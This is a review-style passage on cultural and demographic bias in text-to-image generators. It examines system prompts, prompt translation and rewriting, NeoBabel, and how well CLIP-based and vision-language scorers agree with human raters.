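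In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) examined the system prompts of the generators SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2. SANA's is the longest. It instructs the language model to add details such as colours, textures and spatial relationships, and includes examples. One expands "A busy city street" into a street with a double-decker bus and glass skyscrapers, which would suit London or Hong Kong better than most cities.

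The other system prompts are much shorter. Qwen-Image's tells the model to describe the objects and background, and FLUX.2's tells the model to focus on objects, their attributes and their relationships "without speculation". OmniGen2's only describes a helpful assistant that generates high-quality images.

The researchers compared these generators with four that use both CLIP and T5: two sizes of Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1 Kontext. They wrote 1,024 prompts, covering 256 occupations at four levels of detail. The first level names only the occupation ("A botanist"). The second adds a demographic attribute ("An Asian botanist"), the third also adds an activity, and the fourth is a long description written by a language model. Each generator produced ten pictures per prompt, and a vision-language model, Llama 3.2, classified the apparent gender, age, ethnicity and appearance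 of the people in them. The researchers didn't score attributes specified in the prompt.

Their bias score compares the mix of people with an even split. With the usual Euclidean distance, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{bias}=\frac{\lVert\hat p-u\rVert_2}{\sqrt{1-1/K}},$$

where $\hat p$ lists the shares of the K categories among the pictures and u gives every category a share of 1/K. The score is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone belongs to one category.

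Park and colleagues used three gender categories, so five men and five women would score 0.5 under this formula because the third category is empty. A score of 0.93 corresponds to a split of about 95 to 5 between men and women. The score doesn't show which group dominates, so a generator that drew only white people would get the same ethnicity score as one that drew only Asian people.

With Llama as the judge, the generators with language-model encoders had higher average scores at all four levels. Park and colleagues then repeated the evaluation for six of the eight generators with two other judges, and separately with different age categories.

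| Generator | Text encoder | InternVL3 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Different age categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 0.823 | 0.808 | 0.667 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | CLIP and T5 | 0.806 | 0.748 | 0.699 |
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.688 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | CLIP and T5 | 0.842 | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| SANA 1.5 | Gemma 2 | 0.862 | 0.859 | 0.685 |
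| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.867 | 0.897 | 0.728 |

Qwen-Image had the highest score every time, but the two groups didn't differ consistently. FLUX.1 Kontext scored higher than SANA with GPT-4o as the judge, as did both FLUX.1-dev and the larger Stable Diffusion model with the different age categories. The groups also differ in their training data and image-generating networks, so even a consistent gap wouldn't show that language-model encoders cause more skew.

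### Changing only the instructions

In the more informative test, Park and colleagues kept each generator's weights fixed and changed only its system prompt. They tried removing the system prompt, and they also developed FairPro, in which the generator's own language model identifies stereotypes the user's prompt might produce and writes a new system prompt to avoid them. FairPro is meant to preserve anything the user specified, so "a male art teacher" should remain a man.

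| Generator | System prompt | Gender | Ethnicity | Average of four attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | Default | 0.925 | 0.826 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image | None | 0.917 | 0.809 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-Image | FairPro | 0.816 | 0.741 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5 | Default | 0.906 | 0.828 | 0.876 |
| SANA 1.5 | None | 0.916 | 0.799 | 0.867 |
| SANA 1.5 | FairPro | 0.771 | 0.709 | 0.790 |

Removing the default system prompt lowered the average by only about 0.01, and SANA's gender score rose slightly. The default prompt can therefore account for very little of the skew in these two generators. Park and colleagues describe its influence as strong, but FairPro's results support that description better than the effect of removing the prompt does.

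FairPro made a clearer difference. If every prompt had the same split and no one fell into the third category, Qwen-Image's gender scores would correspond to a change from about 95:5 to 87:13, which is still far from even. FairPro also slightly lowered SANA's CLIP score on the simplest prompts, from 0.275 to 0.262.

FairPro shows that text alone can change who appears in the images, since the image-generating network stayed the same. But as with *LightFair*, reducing the skew doesn't show what caused it.

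The wording of the instruction also affected bias. A fixed fairness instruction, not tailored to the user's prompt, increased the bias score on the simplest prompts from 0.859 to 0.880 for Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.872 for SANA. Developers therefore can't assume that a general request for fairness will reduce bias.

Park and colleagues also looked for the skew in the text itself and found that the vectors for occupations had weaker associations with gender without the default system prompt. They then had the language models continue the prompts and compared the text with the pictures. The text and pictures matched on demographic attributes 64% of the time.

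That agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. If, to use invented numbers, 75% of the texts described men and 75% of the pictures showed men, with no connection between the two, they would still agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The generator also receives only vectors from the language model, not this continuation.

All these measurements concern people, not homes or settings. Researchers could test settings without training a new model by prompting SANA with phrases such as "a street" and "a house", with and without its default instructions. A third version could keep the instructions but replace the double-decker bus and glass skyscrapers with details from a street in Lagos. If that replacement changed the pictures, the example in the instructions would be responsible for at least that part of the default.

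## Translating or rewriting the prompt before generation

Many image services translate the user's prompt into English, add detail to it, or do both before passing it to the text encoder. Translation suits generators trained on English captions, but it can remove the only hint that the user had a particular culture in mind. The alternative to translation is a generator that accepts prompts in their original language. Rewriting can restore a cultural reference, though often as a stereotype.

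### Two Chinese words

If a user types 婚礼 and a translator correctly turns it into "wedding", the generator receives the same text as it would from an English speaker. The picture will show a wedding, but with the same Western default. Translation has this effect with any encoder, while distillation only approximates it.

*CTA-Flux* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loss in images of people. It reports that a description of a person in Chinese typically leads to Asian features and surroundings, while the equivalent English description leads mostly to Western ones. The paper gives no count, but the finding is consistent with the portraits of a boy in sunglasses that AltDiffusion generated from English and Chinese prompts.

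A translator could keep the hint by writing "a Chinese wedding". Shi and colleagues found that naming the culture made pictures much more recognisably local, so this might work well. But it assumes that the user wants a Chinese setting, which would be wrong for a Chinese speaker illustrating a French novel.

Translating the prompt into English helps with 桌子, the Chinese word for "table". *Lost in Translation?* shows that Stable Diffusion 2 draws irrelevant pictures for this word. The model's English-trained encoder learned too little Chinese. If a translator turns the word into "table", the generator can draw one, though it may be a Western dining table.

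In the PEA-Diffusion tests described earlier, translation did not worsen results for general prompts but roughly halved the success rate for culturally specific ones. The higher success rate without translation required an adapter trained on Chinese captions, so an unmodified English generator wouldn't match it.

### When the translation is wrong

Both examples assume a correct translation. CoCo-CroLa, Saxon and Wang's test of single nouns, relied on commercial services to translate its word lists. When *Lost in Translation?* checked those lists, fluent speakers questioned 4.7% of the Spanish translations, 8.8% of the Chinese and 12.9% of the Japanese. Some of these were just too casual or too literary, but others named the wrong thing.

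| English noun | Language | Translation in the test | Usual meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Japanese | ロック | Rock music |
| Bike | Japanese | バイク | Motorcycle |
| Table | Chinese | 表 | Table of data |
| Suit | Chinese | 适合 | To be suitable |
| Tent | Spanish | tienda | Shop |

The researchers corrected the words and generated new pictures with AltDiffusion and three versions of Stable Diffusion. They then tested whether larger corrections, as measured with a multilingual text model, brought the pictures closer to those for the English noun. For AltDiffusion the correlation was 0.73 in both Japanese and Chinese and 0.90 in Spanish, but for Stable Diffusion 2 it was only 0.09 in Japanese and 0.16 in Chinese. Correct wording evidently helps only if the encoder can handle the language. For example, the Chinese correction for "suit" greatly improved AltDiffusion's score but slightly lowered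 Stable Diffusion 2's.

These error rates partly undermine the earlier concept coverage scores, since a motorcycle is a correct image for バイク. But they don't explain Stable Diffusion's large gaps in Chinese and Japanese, which remained after the corrections.

A service that translates prompts works in the other direction, into English, so its error rates may differ, but it faces similar ambiguities. Gong and colleagues point out that English uses "crane" for both a bird and a machine, while Chinese has a word for each. A user who asks for 鹤, the bird, could get a building site because the translator replaced a clear word with an ambiguous one. *Lost in Translation?* recommends translating words within sentences, such as "watch for falling rocks", but a plain prompt is often one or two words long.

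### NeoBabel and direct prompts in six languages

Derakhshani, Varghese and colleagues (2025) built NeoBabel, an image generator, to avoid translating prompts. It accepts prompts in English, Chinese, Dutch, French, Hindi and Persian. They started with Gemma 2, a multilingual language model, and trained it to fill in missing parts of images. The resulting two-billion-parameter network both processes the prompt and generates the image, so it needs no separate text encoder.

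The University of Amsterdam's *An inclusive AI image generator for non-English speakers* (2026) illustrates the need for such a generator with a Dutch prompt for a table and a bear. Most of the generators mishandled the Dutch word for "bear", which is "beer". The article presents this as a translation error, but a translator that recognised the sentence as Dutch would have written "bear". It seems more likely that the generators processed "beer" as the English word, in which case translation would have solved the problem. A better example of the need for such a generator is "gezellig", a Dutch word that combines cosiness, good company and belonging. Derakhshani and colleagues note that it has no direct English equivalent.

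NeoBabel's training set has 124 million picture-caption pairs, made from about 39 million pictures. For most of the pictures, a vision-language model wrote a detailed English caption. Translation software then put the captions of about 17 million pictures into the other five languages. NeoBabel doesn't need to translate prompts, but it learned its other languages from translated captions. Its pictures came from collections with English captions or labels, including four million that Midjourney generated.

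To test the model, the researchers translated two English benchmarks and had people correct the results. The first, m-GenEval, tests whether pictures have the right objects, colours, numbers and positions. The second, m-DPG, uses long descriptions. NeoBabel averaged 0.75 on m-GenEval and 0.68 on m-DPG, compared with 0.64 and 0.59 for BLIP3-o, an open model with eight billion parameters. These are the m-DPG scores by language:

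| Model | English | Chinese | Dutch | French | Hindi | Persian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeoBabel | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| BLIP3-o, 8 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Janus Pro, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The other two models also build on multilingual language models, but they were reportedly trained to generate images using only English data. The comparison is good evidence that translated captions improve concept coverage.

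Derakhshani and colleagues say that NeoBabel is 2.8 times as fast as translating first and uses 59% less memory, but they don't compare picture quality, so their results don't show that direct prompting gives better pictures than translation. The table allows a rough comparison. With a perfect translator, BLIP3-o would score 0.80 in every language, which is above NeoBabel's scores in all six. In Hindi, translation errors would have to lower BLIP3-o's score by 0.17 points before NeoBabel matched it. This comparison is biased towards translation, because the prompts were originally English and probably contain few words as hard to translate as "gezellig".

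NeoBabel's training data also suggest that it would use much the same cultural default in all six languages, because the translated captions pair the same picture with "a wedding" in Dutch and in Hindi. On one measure of visual similarity, NeoBabel's pictures from prompts in other languages scored 0.61 against its pictures from English prompts, compared with 0.45 for BLIP3-o. The prompts were detailed and left little room for cultural variation, so these scores don't show what NeoBabel would draw for a plain prompt. Cees Snoek, one of its developers, told the University of Amsterdam that culturally specific pictures are the next step and will require culture-specific data.

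Gong and colleagues include such data in their method for adapting FLUX to Chinese. They keep FLUX's image-generating network fixed and add a Chinese-capable language model, Qwen2.5, with new layers that connect the two. In the first stage, they train these layers on Chinese and English prompts, aligning the new text features with those of the original English encoder. In the second stage, they use only Chinese data about culturally specific concepts. The first stage would tend to copy the English default, and the second could change it for Chinese prompts.

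### What commercial systems add

Commercial services usually rewrite the prompt as well as translating it. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* examines this step in OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Imagen 4. These systems return the rewritten prompt through their APIs but don't display it in their web versions. The researchers had also planned to test xAI's system, but it stopped returning the rewritten prompt around March 2026.

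The prompt set starts with 280 English prompts about everyday situations, 20 on each of 14 subjects, such as housing, religion and politics. Each prompt has a plain version, such as "a living room", and 31 versions that add a place and are translated into a language used there, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. The 31 pairs of place and language cover 15 languages, and the full set has 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts. Native speakers checked the translations.

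DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, so someone who writes to them in Finnish is using a translator, perhaps without knowing it. If the image model receives the returned text instead of the original prompt, its text encoder never processes Finnish. An audit that found poor or stereotyped pictures for Finnish prompts would then have tested how the rewriter handles Finnish and how the generator handles English. GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of its rewritten prompts in languages other than English, so the same service may translate one request and not the next.

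The additions can be conspicuous. DALL-E 3 expanded "an opposition politician in Australia" with the Sydney Opera House and a koala. For an Arabic prompt about a person doing sports in Egypt, it put the pyramids in the background. It also turned the prompt "a family" into an East Asian mother, a white father and three children of other backgrounds having a picnic with sandwiches and lemonade. Rewriting can therefore make the people in a picture more varied than the generator might by default, although the food and drink in this example would suit a North American park.

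### Markedness and flattening

The researchers' first score, markedness, measures how far the rewrite for a named place is from the rewrite of the plain prompt. With p for the prompt, m for the system, c for the place and its language, and e for the rewritten prompt's vector from a sentence encoder,

$$\mathrm{CMS}(p,m,c)=1-\cos\big(e(p,m,\varnothing),\,e(p,m,c)\big).$$

Averaged over prompts, the United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland in Finnish had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and places in the Middle East and North Africa were close behind. The rewriters seem to default to an American setting, much as the generators did in audits of their images.

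Language could explain part of this ranking. The American and British prompts were in English, like the plain ones, while the Finnish prompts differed from the plain ones in both language and country, and the score can't separate the two effects. But language can't explain the whole ranking, because Germany, prompted in German, had the third-lowest markedness, lower than Australia and India, which were prompted in English.

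The scores also include differences unrelated to culture. A rewriter might place "a couple" on a beach one time and in a café the next. The researchers don't report the distance between two rewrites of the same plain prompt, which would show how much of the score is due to chance. If that distance were also about 0.2, naming the United States would have almost no effect.

The second score, flattening, asks whether a rewriter uses the same few words for a place whatever the subject. The researchers removed place names and gave each remaining added word a TF-IDF score, which is high for words that are common in the rewrites for one place but rare in those for others. Let $V_c$ be all the different words a system added for place c, $T_c$ the ten with the highest scores, and $I_{p,c}$ the words added to prompt p. Then

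$$\text{prevalence}=\frac{|\{t\in V_c:\mathrm{tfidf}(t,c)>\tau\}|}{|V_c|},\qquad \text{spread}=\frac{|\{p:T_c\cap I_{p,c}\neq\varnothing\}|}{|P|},$$

$$\mathrm{CFS}=\frac{\text{prevalence}+\text{spread}}{2}.$$

The threshold τ is the 75th percentile of that system's scores, and |P| is the number of prompts. As an invented example, suppose a system adds 1,000 different words to prompts about Switzerland and 180 of them score above τ, so prevalence is 0.18. If at least one of the top ten words, such as "alps" or "chalet", appears in 252 of the 280 prompts, spread is 0.90 and flattening is 0.54.

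The real scores for Switzerland were above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. Finland's score in Swedish reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average flattening. The rewriters added snow and pine trees to Finnish scenes even when the subject was advertising or politics. They added pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian scenes, and sombreros and mariachi bands to Mexican ones.

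Switzerland and Finland are rich European countries, so this kind of stereotyping doesn't divide neatly between the West and everywhere else. Their position at the top also depends on the formula. The researchers say they chose the ordinary average to penalise an imbalance between prevalence and spread, but a geometric mean would do that better. It would lower the score in the invented Swiss example from 0.54 to √(0.18 × 0.90), or 0.40. A place with a prevalence of 0.35 and a spread of 0.55 would rank below Switzerland on the published formula, with 0.45, but above it on the geometric mean, with 0.44.

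### The same generators with and without rewriting

Stereotypes in a rewritten prompt don't prove that the rewriter causes stereotyped pictures, because the image model might have drawn the same things from the original prompt. Across the three systems, an average of 33% to 46% of the words that distinguished a place's pictures also distinguished its rewritten prompts, but this overlap doesn't establish the cause either.

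The researchers therefore gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open generators that have no rewriting step, FLUX.2-dev and a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each generator used the same settings for both sets of prompts. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers computed both scores from the descriptions. They used prompts about four countries, all in English to avoid the effects of prompt language that Holtermann and colleagues had found.

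Average flattening rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in Stable Diffusion XL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2.

| Country | Stable Diffusion XL, original | Stable Diffusion XL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

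An average of two proportions can't exceed 1, so these figures are probably sums of prevalence and spread. They can be compared with each other but not with the earlier scores for rewritten text. The United Kingdom accounts for about half of the overall increase in Stable Diffusion XL and four fifths of it in FLUX.2.

The changes in individual words are easier to interpret. With FLUX.2, rewriting the prompt raised the share of British pictures whose descriptions included "union", as in Union Jack, from 11.7% to 40.1%. "Desert" rose from 0% to 14.3% for Australia, and "suburban" from 1.8% to 12.9% for the United States. Since each generator's weights stayed the same, the rewritten text must have caused these changes. They occurred in both Stable Diffusion XL, which uses CLIP, and FLUX.2, which uses a Mistral model, so rewriting can produce stereotypes even without a CLIP text encoder.

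Markedness also rose for all four countries in both generators, although India's increase in Stable Diffusion XL could be due to chance. This result is less informative because in FLUX.2 the largest rise was for the United States, whose rewrites added few distinctive words. The score probably also reflects general detail and style. For example, one of GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites specified a "stylized illustration" of a lawyer, which would change the description of the picture for any country.

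In a further test, on Switzerland, the researchers compared three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian, an English prompt ending in "in Switzerland", and GPT-Image-1.5's rewrite of that English prompt. Rewriting the English prompt introduced words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" into the descriptions, while changing only the language introduced words with no clear link to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop".

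The researchers also report a median distance of 0.78 for the effect of rewriting in Stable Diffusion XL, and 0.85 to 0.89 when the language changed too. They conclude that rewriting has an effect beyond that of changing the language. The distances alone are weak support for this, because the researchers give no separate figure for language, and Indian pictures from unrewritten prompts were already 0.775 from the plain ones in the main experiment. They also kept pictures from German, French and Italian prompts that the generator may not have understood. The added words are better evidence, but they come from one rewriting model and cover only one country outside the English-speaking group.

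All the prompts in these comparisons name a country, so the results show that rewriting can strengthen stereotypes in pictures of a named place, but not whether it makes pictures from plain prompts more Western. The researchers also generated pictures from the plain prompts with and without rewriting, but they used these as a baseline and did not compare how Western the two sets looked. They have released the prompts and rewrites, so others could generate the pictures again and ask viewers in several countries which set looks more like home.

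## CLIP-based scores as judges of generated images

Many of the audits described so far used CLIP to judge pictures, and developers also do this when they build generators. The CLIP score, the cosine similarity between a picture's CLIP vector and a text's, is supposed to be higher when the picture fits the text better. But the score also depends on which pictures had captions similar to the text in CLIP's training data, so it can differ between two pictures that fit a plain prompt equally well.

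### Two kitchens

Suppose a generator draws two good pictures for the prompt "a kitchen". One shows a US-style kitchen with an island and a large fridge, and the other shows a Nigerian-style kitchen with a gas burner on the worktop and a stack of aluminium pots. The scores in this table are invented.

| Picture | Score for "a kitchen" | Score for "a kitchen in Nigeria" |
|---|---|---|
| US-style kitchen | 0.26 | 0.23 |
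| Nigerian-style kitchen | 0.24 | 0.27 |

The gap of 0.02 for the plain prompt is realistic. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 showed a gap of 0.023 between photographs from the poorest and richest homes in Dollar Street. CLIP's training multiplies similarities by up to 100 before comparing them. At a scale of 100, a gap of 0.02 gives odds of e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. If CLIP had to match one of these two pictures to "a kitchen", it would give the US-style one a probability of 88%.

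### When a score becomes an objective

Because of this gap, a developer who chooses the generator with the highest average CLIP score favors generators that draw US-style kitchens more often. If generator A draws them 90% of the time and generator B 50% of the time, A averages 0.258 and B 0.250. The scores of real generators can differ by even less. On one CLIP-based measure in *CuRe*, the averages for DALL-E 3, FLUX.1-dev and Ideogram 2.0 were within 0.005 of each other.

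A scorer can also choose among pictures from the same generator, as CLIP does when DALL-E 2 keeps the better of two candidate image vectors. Suppose 60% of the candidates are US-style kitchens, and scores within each style follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03. A random US-style kitchen then outscores a random Nigerian-style one 68% of the time, and the US-style share of the chosen pictures is

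$$0.6^2+2\times0.6\times0.4\times0.68\approx 69\%.$$

The effect can be stronger when the score serves as a reward in training. Let p be the original generator's distribution and r(x) the reward for picture x. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p, a measure of how far the generator has moved, the best possible result is

$$q(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

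With β = 0.01, the odds of a US-style kitchen again grow by a factor of e², from 1.5:1 to about 11:1, a probability of about 92%. Real training may stop well before it reaches this optimum, and developers usually replace the plain CLIP score with a model trained on human preferences.

### Reward models built on CLIP

Three well-known models of this kind are ImageReward, PickScore and HPS (Human Preference Score), all trained on people's judgements of which generated pictures were better. *CulturalFrames* (Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of HPS as a CLIP model fine-tuned on such preferences. PickScore is also a fine-tuned CLIP model. ImageReward is built on BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2. Like CLIP, BLIP was trained on captioned web pictures.

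Fine-tuning CLIP on human judgments could reduce its cultural bias or add to it, depending on who judged the pictures and what the prompts asked for. Nayak and colleagues suspect that HPS did poorly in their tests because its annotators and prompts weren't varied enough. People who compare two pictures side by side also tend to choose the better-looking one. Raters in *CulturalFrames* judged pictures one at a time, and their overall scores correlated more strongly with how well the picture matched the prompt (0.68) than with its quality (0.45).

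General preference can be a poor guide to how well a generator depicts people's cultures. In a popular online arena where users choose between two pictures, the ratings imply that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large would beat version 1.5 about 93% of the time. *CuRe* asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to find the pictured thing in their own country. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 2.99, and version 1.5 averaged 2.72.

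### Recognising objects and places

CLIP scores are more trustworthy for some questions than for others. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*, collected more than 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotators looked at real photographs and generated images of six things, including cars, cooking pots and plates of food, and judged whether the object was present and which regions had similar objects and backgrounds.

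With a suitable threshold, the CLIP score for an object's name was highly reliable at detecting whether the object was in the picture, but the score for a region's name was generally unreliable as a measure of whether the picture represented that region. For example, a CLIP score can confirm that a picture shows a car, but it is much weaker evidence that the picture represents Africa.

Human judgments were also an uncertain standard, because annotators in different places often disagreed about whether an exaggerated, stereotyped scene represented a region. No single group of raters can therefore decide the question. Hall and colleagues recommend asking people both inside and outside the region and avoiding majority votes that hide such disagreements.

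In the same study, CLIP and DINOv2 matched people's judgements of similarity between pictures better than Inception v3 did. CLIP uses only its image encoder for these comparisons. The result gives some support to the audits that used CLIP to compare plain pictures with American ones. It weakens the finding in *DIG In* that plain pictures of everyday objects favoured no region, because that audit relied on Inception v3.

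Holtermann and colleagues compared CLIP's judgments with people's on whether a picture looks more like the culture named in the prompt or the one associated with the prompt's language. For each of the 450 validation pictures, they used CLIP to score two captions of the form "A photo of a German person", one for each culture, and took the culture with the higher score as CLIP's answer.

| Pictures | CLIP score, agreement with people | Surface-over-Semantics score, agreement with people |
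|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 78.2% | 74.0% |
| Without English prompts | 76.3% | 79.1% |

CLIP did better overall only because of the English prompts, and it did worse for every non-European language. The captions were apparently all in English, so CLIP's poor grasp of Hindi or Korean can't fully explain the worse results. CLIP may also be worse at recognising those cultures. A multilingual CLIP still trailed the new score outside English. However, the 2.8-point difference is only about ten pictures, so the two methods are close, and the CLIP score is usable for this coarse choice between two named cultures.

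### Judging cultural detail

*CuRe* set a harder test, with 300 cultural artefacts from 64 countries, such as the Ghanaian dumpling banku. Three people from each artefact's country rated pictures of it generated by FLUX.1-dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the range of each scorer's rank correlation with these ratings across the three generators. SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, stands in for CLIP here.

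| Scorer | "Likely to be found in your country" | "Likely to be the named thing" |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, artefact's name | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.31 to 0.35 |
| SigLIP 2, country only | 0.07 to 0.20 | −0.04 to 0.11 |
| PickScore | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| ImageReward | 0.16 to 0.23 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| HPS v2 | 0.18 to 0.24 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.37 to 0.41 |

No scorer's results closely matched the raters' answers. Some of the mismatch must come from the raters, since there were only three and they may have disagreed. But the same raters' answers correlated better with scores for the artefact's name than with scores for the country alone. This agrees with the finding that CLIP detects objects better than places.

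The weak result for country names bears on the study by Ventura and colleagues, which compared pictures with phrases such as "a photo with Spanish style". When *CuRe* applied that study's measure with SigLIP 2, the correlation with the first question was only 0.10 to 0.19. The study's averages over many concepts can still be informative, because averaging cancels random errors in individual pictures, though not a bias that recurs in every picture.

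*CuRe* also checked for generative entanglement between scorers and generators trained on the same images. It scored six generators with OpenAI's CLIP, SigLIP 2 and a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, using a measure that combines the artefact's name, category and country.

| Generator | CLIP trained on LAION-2B | OpenAI's CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.255 | 0.230 | 0.113 |
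| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.251 | 0.225 | 0.115 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.240 | 0.229 | 0.107 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.105 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.218 | 0.209 | 0.094 |
| Ideogram 2.0 | 0.214 | 0.195 | 0.096 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on LAION-2B. Its lead over DALL-E 3 shrinks from 0.021 on the LAION-trained scorer to 0.007 on OpenAI's and 0.002 on SigLIP 2. The scorers use different scales, but the lead also shrinks relative to the spread of each scorer's scores. Shared training images are a plausible cause, but the comparison can't prove it because the three scorers differ in other ways.

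Entanglement can't explain every error. All three scorers ranked Stable Diffusion 1.5 above FLUX.1-dev, whereas the human raters put FLUX.1-dev slightly ahead, averaging 2.81 against 2.72. That difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support the scorers' ranking.

### A train or a Thai dance

CLIP makes a particular kind of error when the text isn't in English. In *Evaluating Perspectival Biases in Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Saengsukhiran, Chomphooyod and colleagues (2026) collected pictures of 138 common concepts from 16 countries. For each query, a model had to choose among three pictures. For the Thai word for "train", the choices might be a British train, a Thai dance and the Eiffel Tower. The researchers left out Thai trains, so a model could match either the word's meaning or the culture of its language, but not both.

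| Model | Right object, other culture | Wrong object, culture of the query's language | Unrelated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 51.2% | 40.8% | 8.0% |
| Chinese CLIP | 56.4% | 31.7% | 12.0% |
| CLIP with XLM-R text encoder (L/14) | 85.5% | 6.8% | 7.6% |
| GME-Qwen2-7B | 84.6% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Jina-E-v4 | 87.6% | 7.2% | 5.2% |

When CLIP chose wrongly, it picked the picture from the language's culture about five times as often as the unrelated one. With the multilingual XLM-R encoder, the two kinds of error were about equally common. GME-Qwen2-7B, which builds on a multimodal language model, made few errors, but they favoured the language's culture by almost three to one.

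Saengsukhiran and colleagues conclude that CLIP falls back on cultural origin when it can't interpret a non-Latin script. The XLM-R version had similar trouble with Yoruba, despite its Latin alphabet. These results come from CLIP-type models without a generator, so they are independent evidence that the encoder carries the language cue. They also extend the association test by Struppek and colleagues from single letters to whole words.

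A developer who scored pictures against the user's original Thai prompt could therefore reward a picture of a Thai dance over one of a train. Most audits in earlier sections avoided this by scoring pictures against English text or other pictures.

The same researchers also tested the reverse, giving each model a photograph and having it rank captions in 36 languages. Captions in widely used languages such as English tended to rank above equally accurate ones in other languages. The researchers measured this by comparing the languages in the top ten with an even split, giving more weight to higher places. CLIP scored 15.40 and the best XLM-R version scored 12.67, where lower is better.

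They describe 12.67 as near zero, which is hard to reconcile with the numbers. Ten places can't be divided evenly among 36 languages, so even an unbiased model would probably score well above zero. The measure can be used to rank models, but it doesn't show how strongly any of them favours English.

### Do vision-language judges do better?

A vision-language model can answer questions about a picture instead of producing a single similarity score, and its answers may draw on information that the prompt leaves out. *CulturalFrames* tests this with 983 prompts about greetings, etiquette, family life, religion and important dates in ten countries. One prompt asks for a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. People who know the ceremony expect a sacred fire and a priest, but the prompt mentions neither, so a picture without them could still get a high CLIP score.

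Three people from the relevant country rated each of 3,637 pictures from four generators. The CLIP score consistently agreed poorly with their ratings. The scores that agreed best came from VIEScore, which has GPT-4o judge the picture and explain its score, and UnifiedReward, a smaller open model trained to judge pictures.

| Correlation with ratings | Fit to the prompt | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
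| VIEScore | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| One person with another | 0.38 | 0.42 |

The judges agreed with people fairly close to as often as people agreed with each other, though people's own agreement was low. The general model that UnifiedReward builds on reached a correlation of only 0.17 for fit to the prompt, and extra training that did not target culture raised this to 0.31. Giving GPT-4o the human raters' guidelines helped much less, raising its correlation from 0.30 to 0.32.

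A judge can also reach a reasonable score for the wrong reasons. Nayak and colleagues had four language models rate how well VIEScore's explanations matched the faults people had found, and the average rating was 2.19 out of 5. In *CuRe*, Gemini 2.0 Flash overlooked local details and sometimes praised a picture for features of the wrong culture, such as Chinese features in a picture of the Korean festival Chuseok. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old models, so current judges may do better.

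Giving the scorer real photographs can help more than using a larger model. When *CuRe* asked people how similar each generated picture was to four real ones, the scores from three image encoders that compared it with real photographs had correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 with people's answers. Gemini, which was also given photographs, reached 0.39 or 0.40. Someone still has to choose the photographs, and if they are outdated, outdated pictures would score higher.

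Switching to a vision-language judge doesn't always remove CLIP from the measurement. VQAScore, another measure in *CulturalFrames*, uses a model called CLIP-FlanT5. BLIP-2, which Ventura and colleagues used as a second judge, also takes its image encoder from a CLIP-type model, so their two checks were only partly independent.

### Which findings rest on CLIP

The low scores for photographs of poor homes, the association between letters and cultures, and the choice of a Thai dance over a train are all facts about CLIP itself, so using CLIP to measure them is not circular. But when researchers use CLIP to describe what a generator drew, a bias in the measurement could look like a bias in the pictures.

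| Finding | Main measurement | Check without CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures most resemble the United States and India | Ratings in 27 countries | CLIP not used for the ratings |
| Pictures of a plain "person" most resemble people from the United States and Australia | CLIP image vectors | Researchers' sorting by eye supports the general pattern |
| Plain scenes resemble American ones in five open generators | CLIP image vectors | Published examples look alike |
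| Plain everyday objects favour no region | Inception v3 | CLIP not used for this comparison |
| The prompt's language can override the named culture | OpenCLIP image vectors | DINOv2, human raters and picture descriptions agree |
| A foreign letter changes who or what appears | OpenCLIP scores | Visible in published examples |
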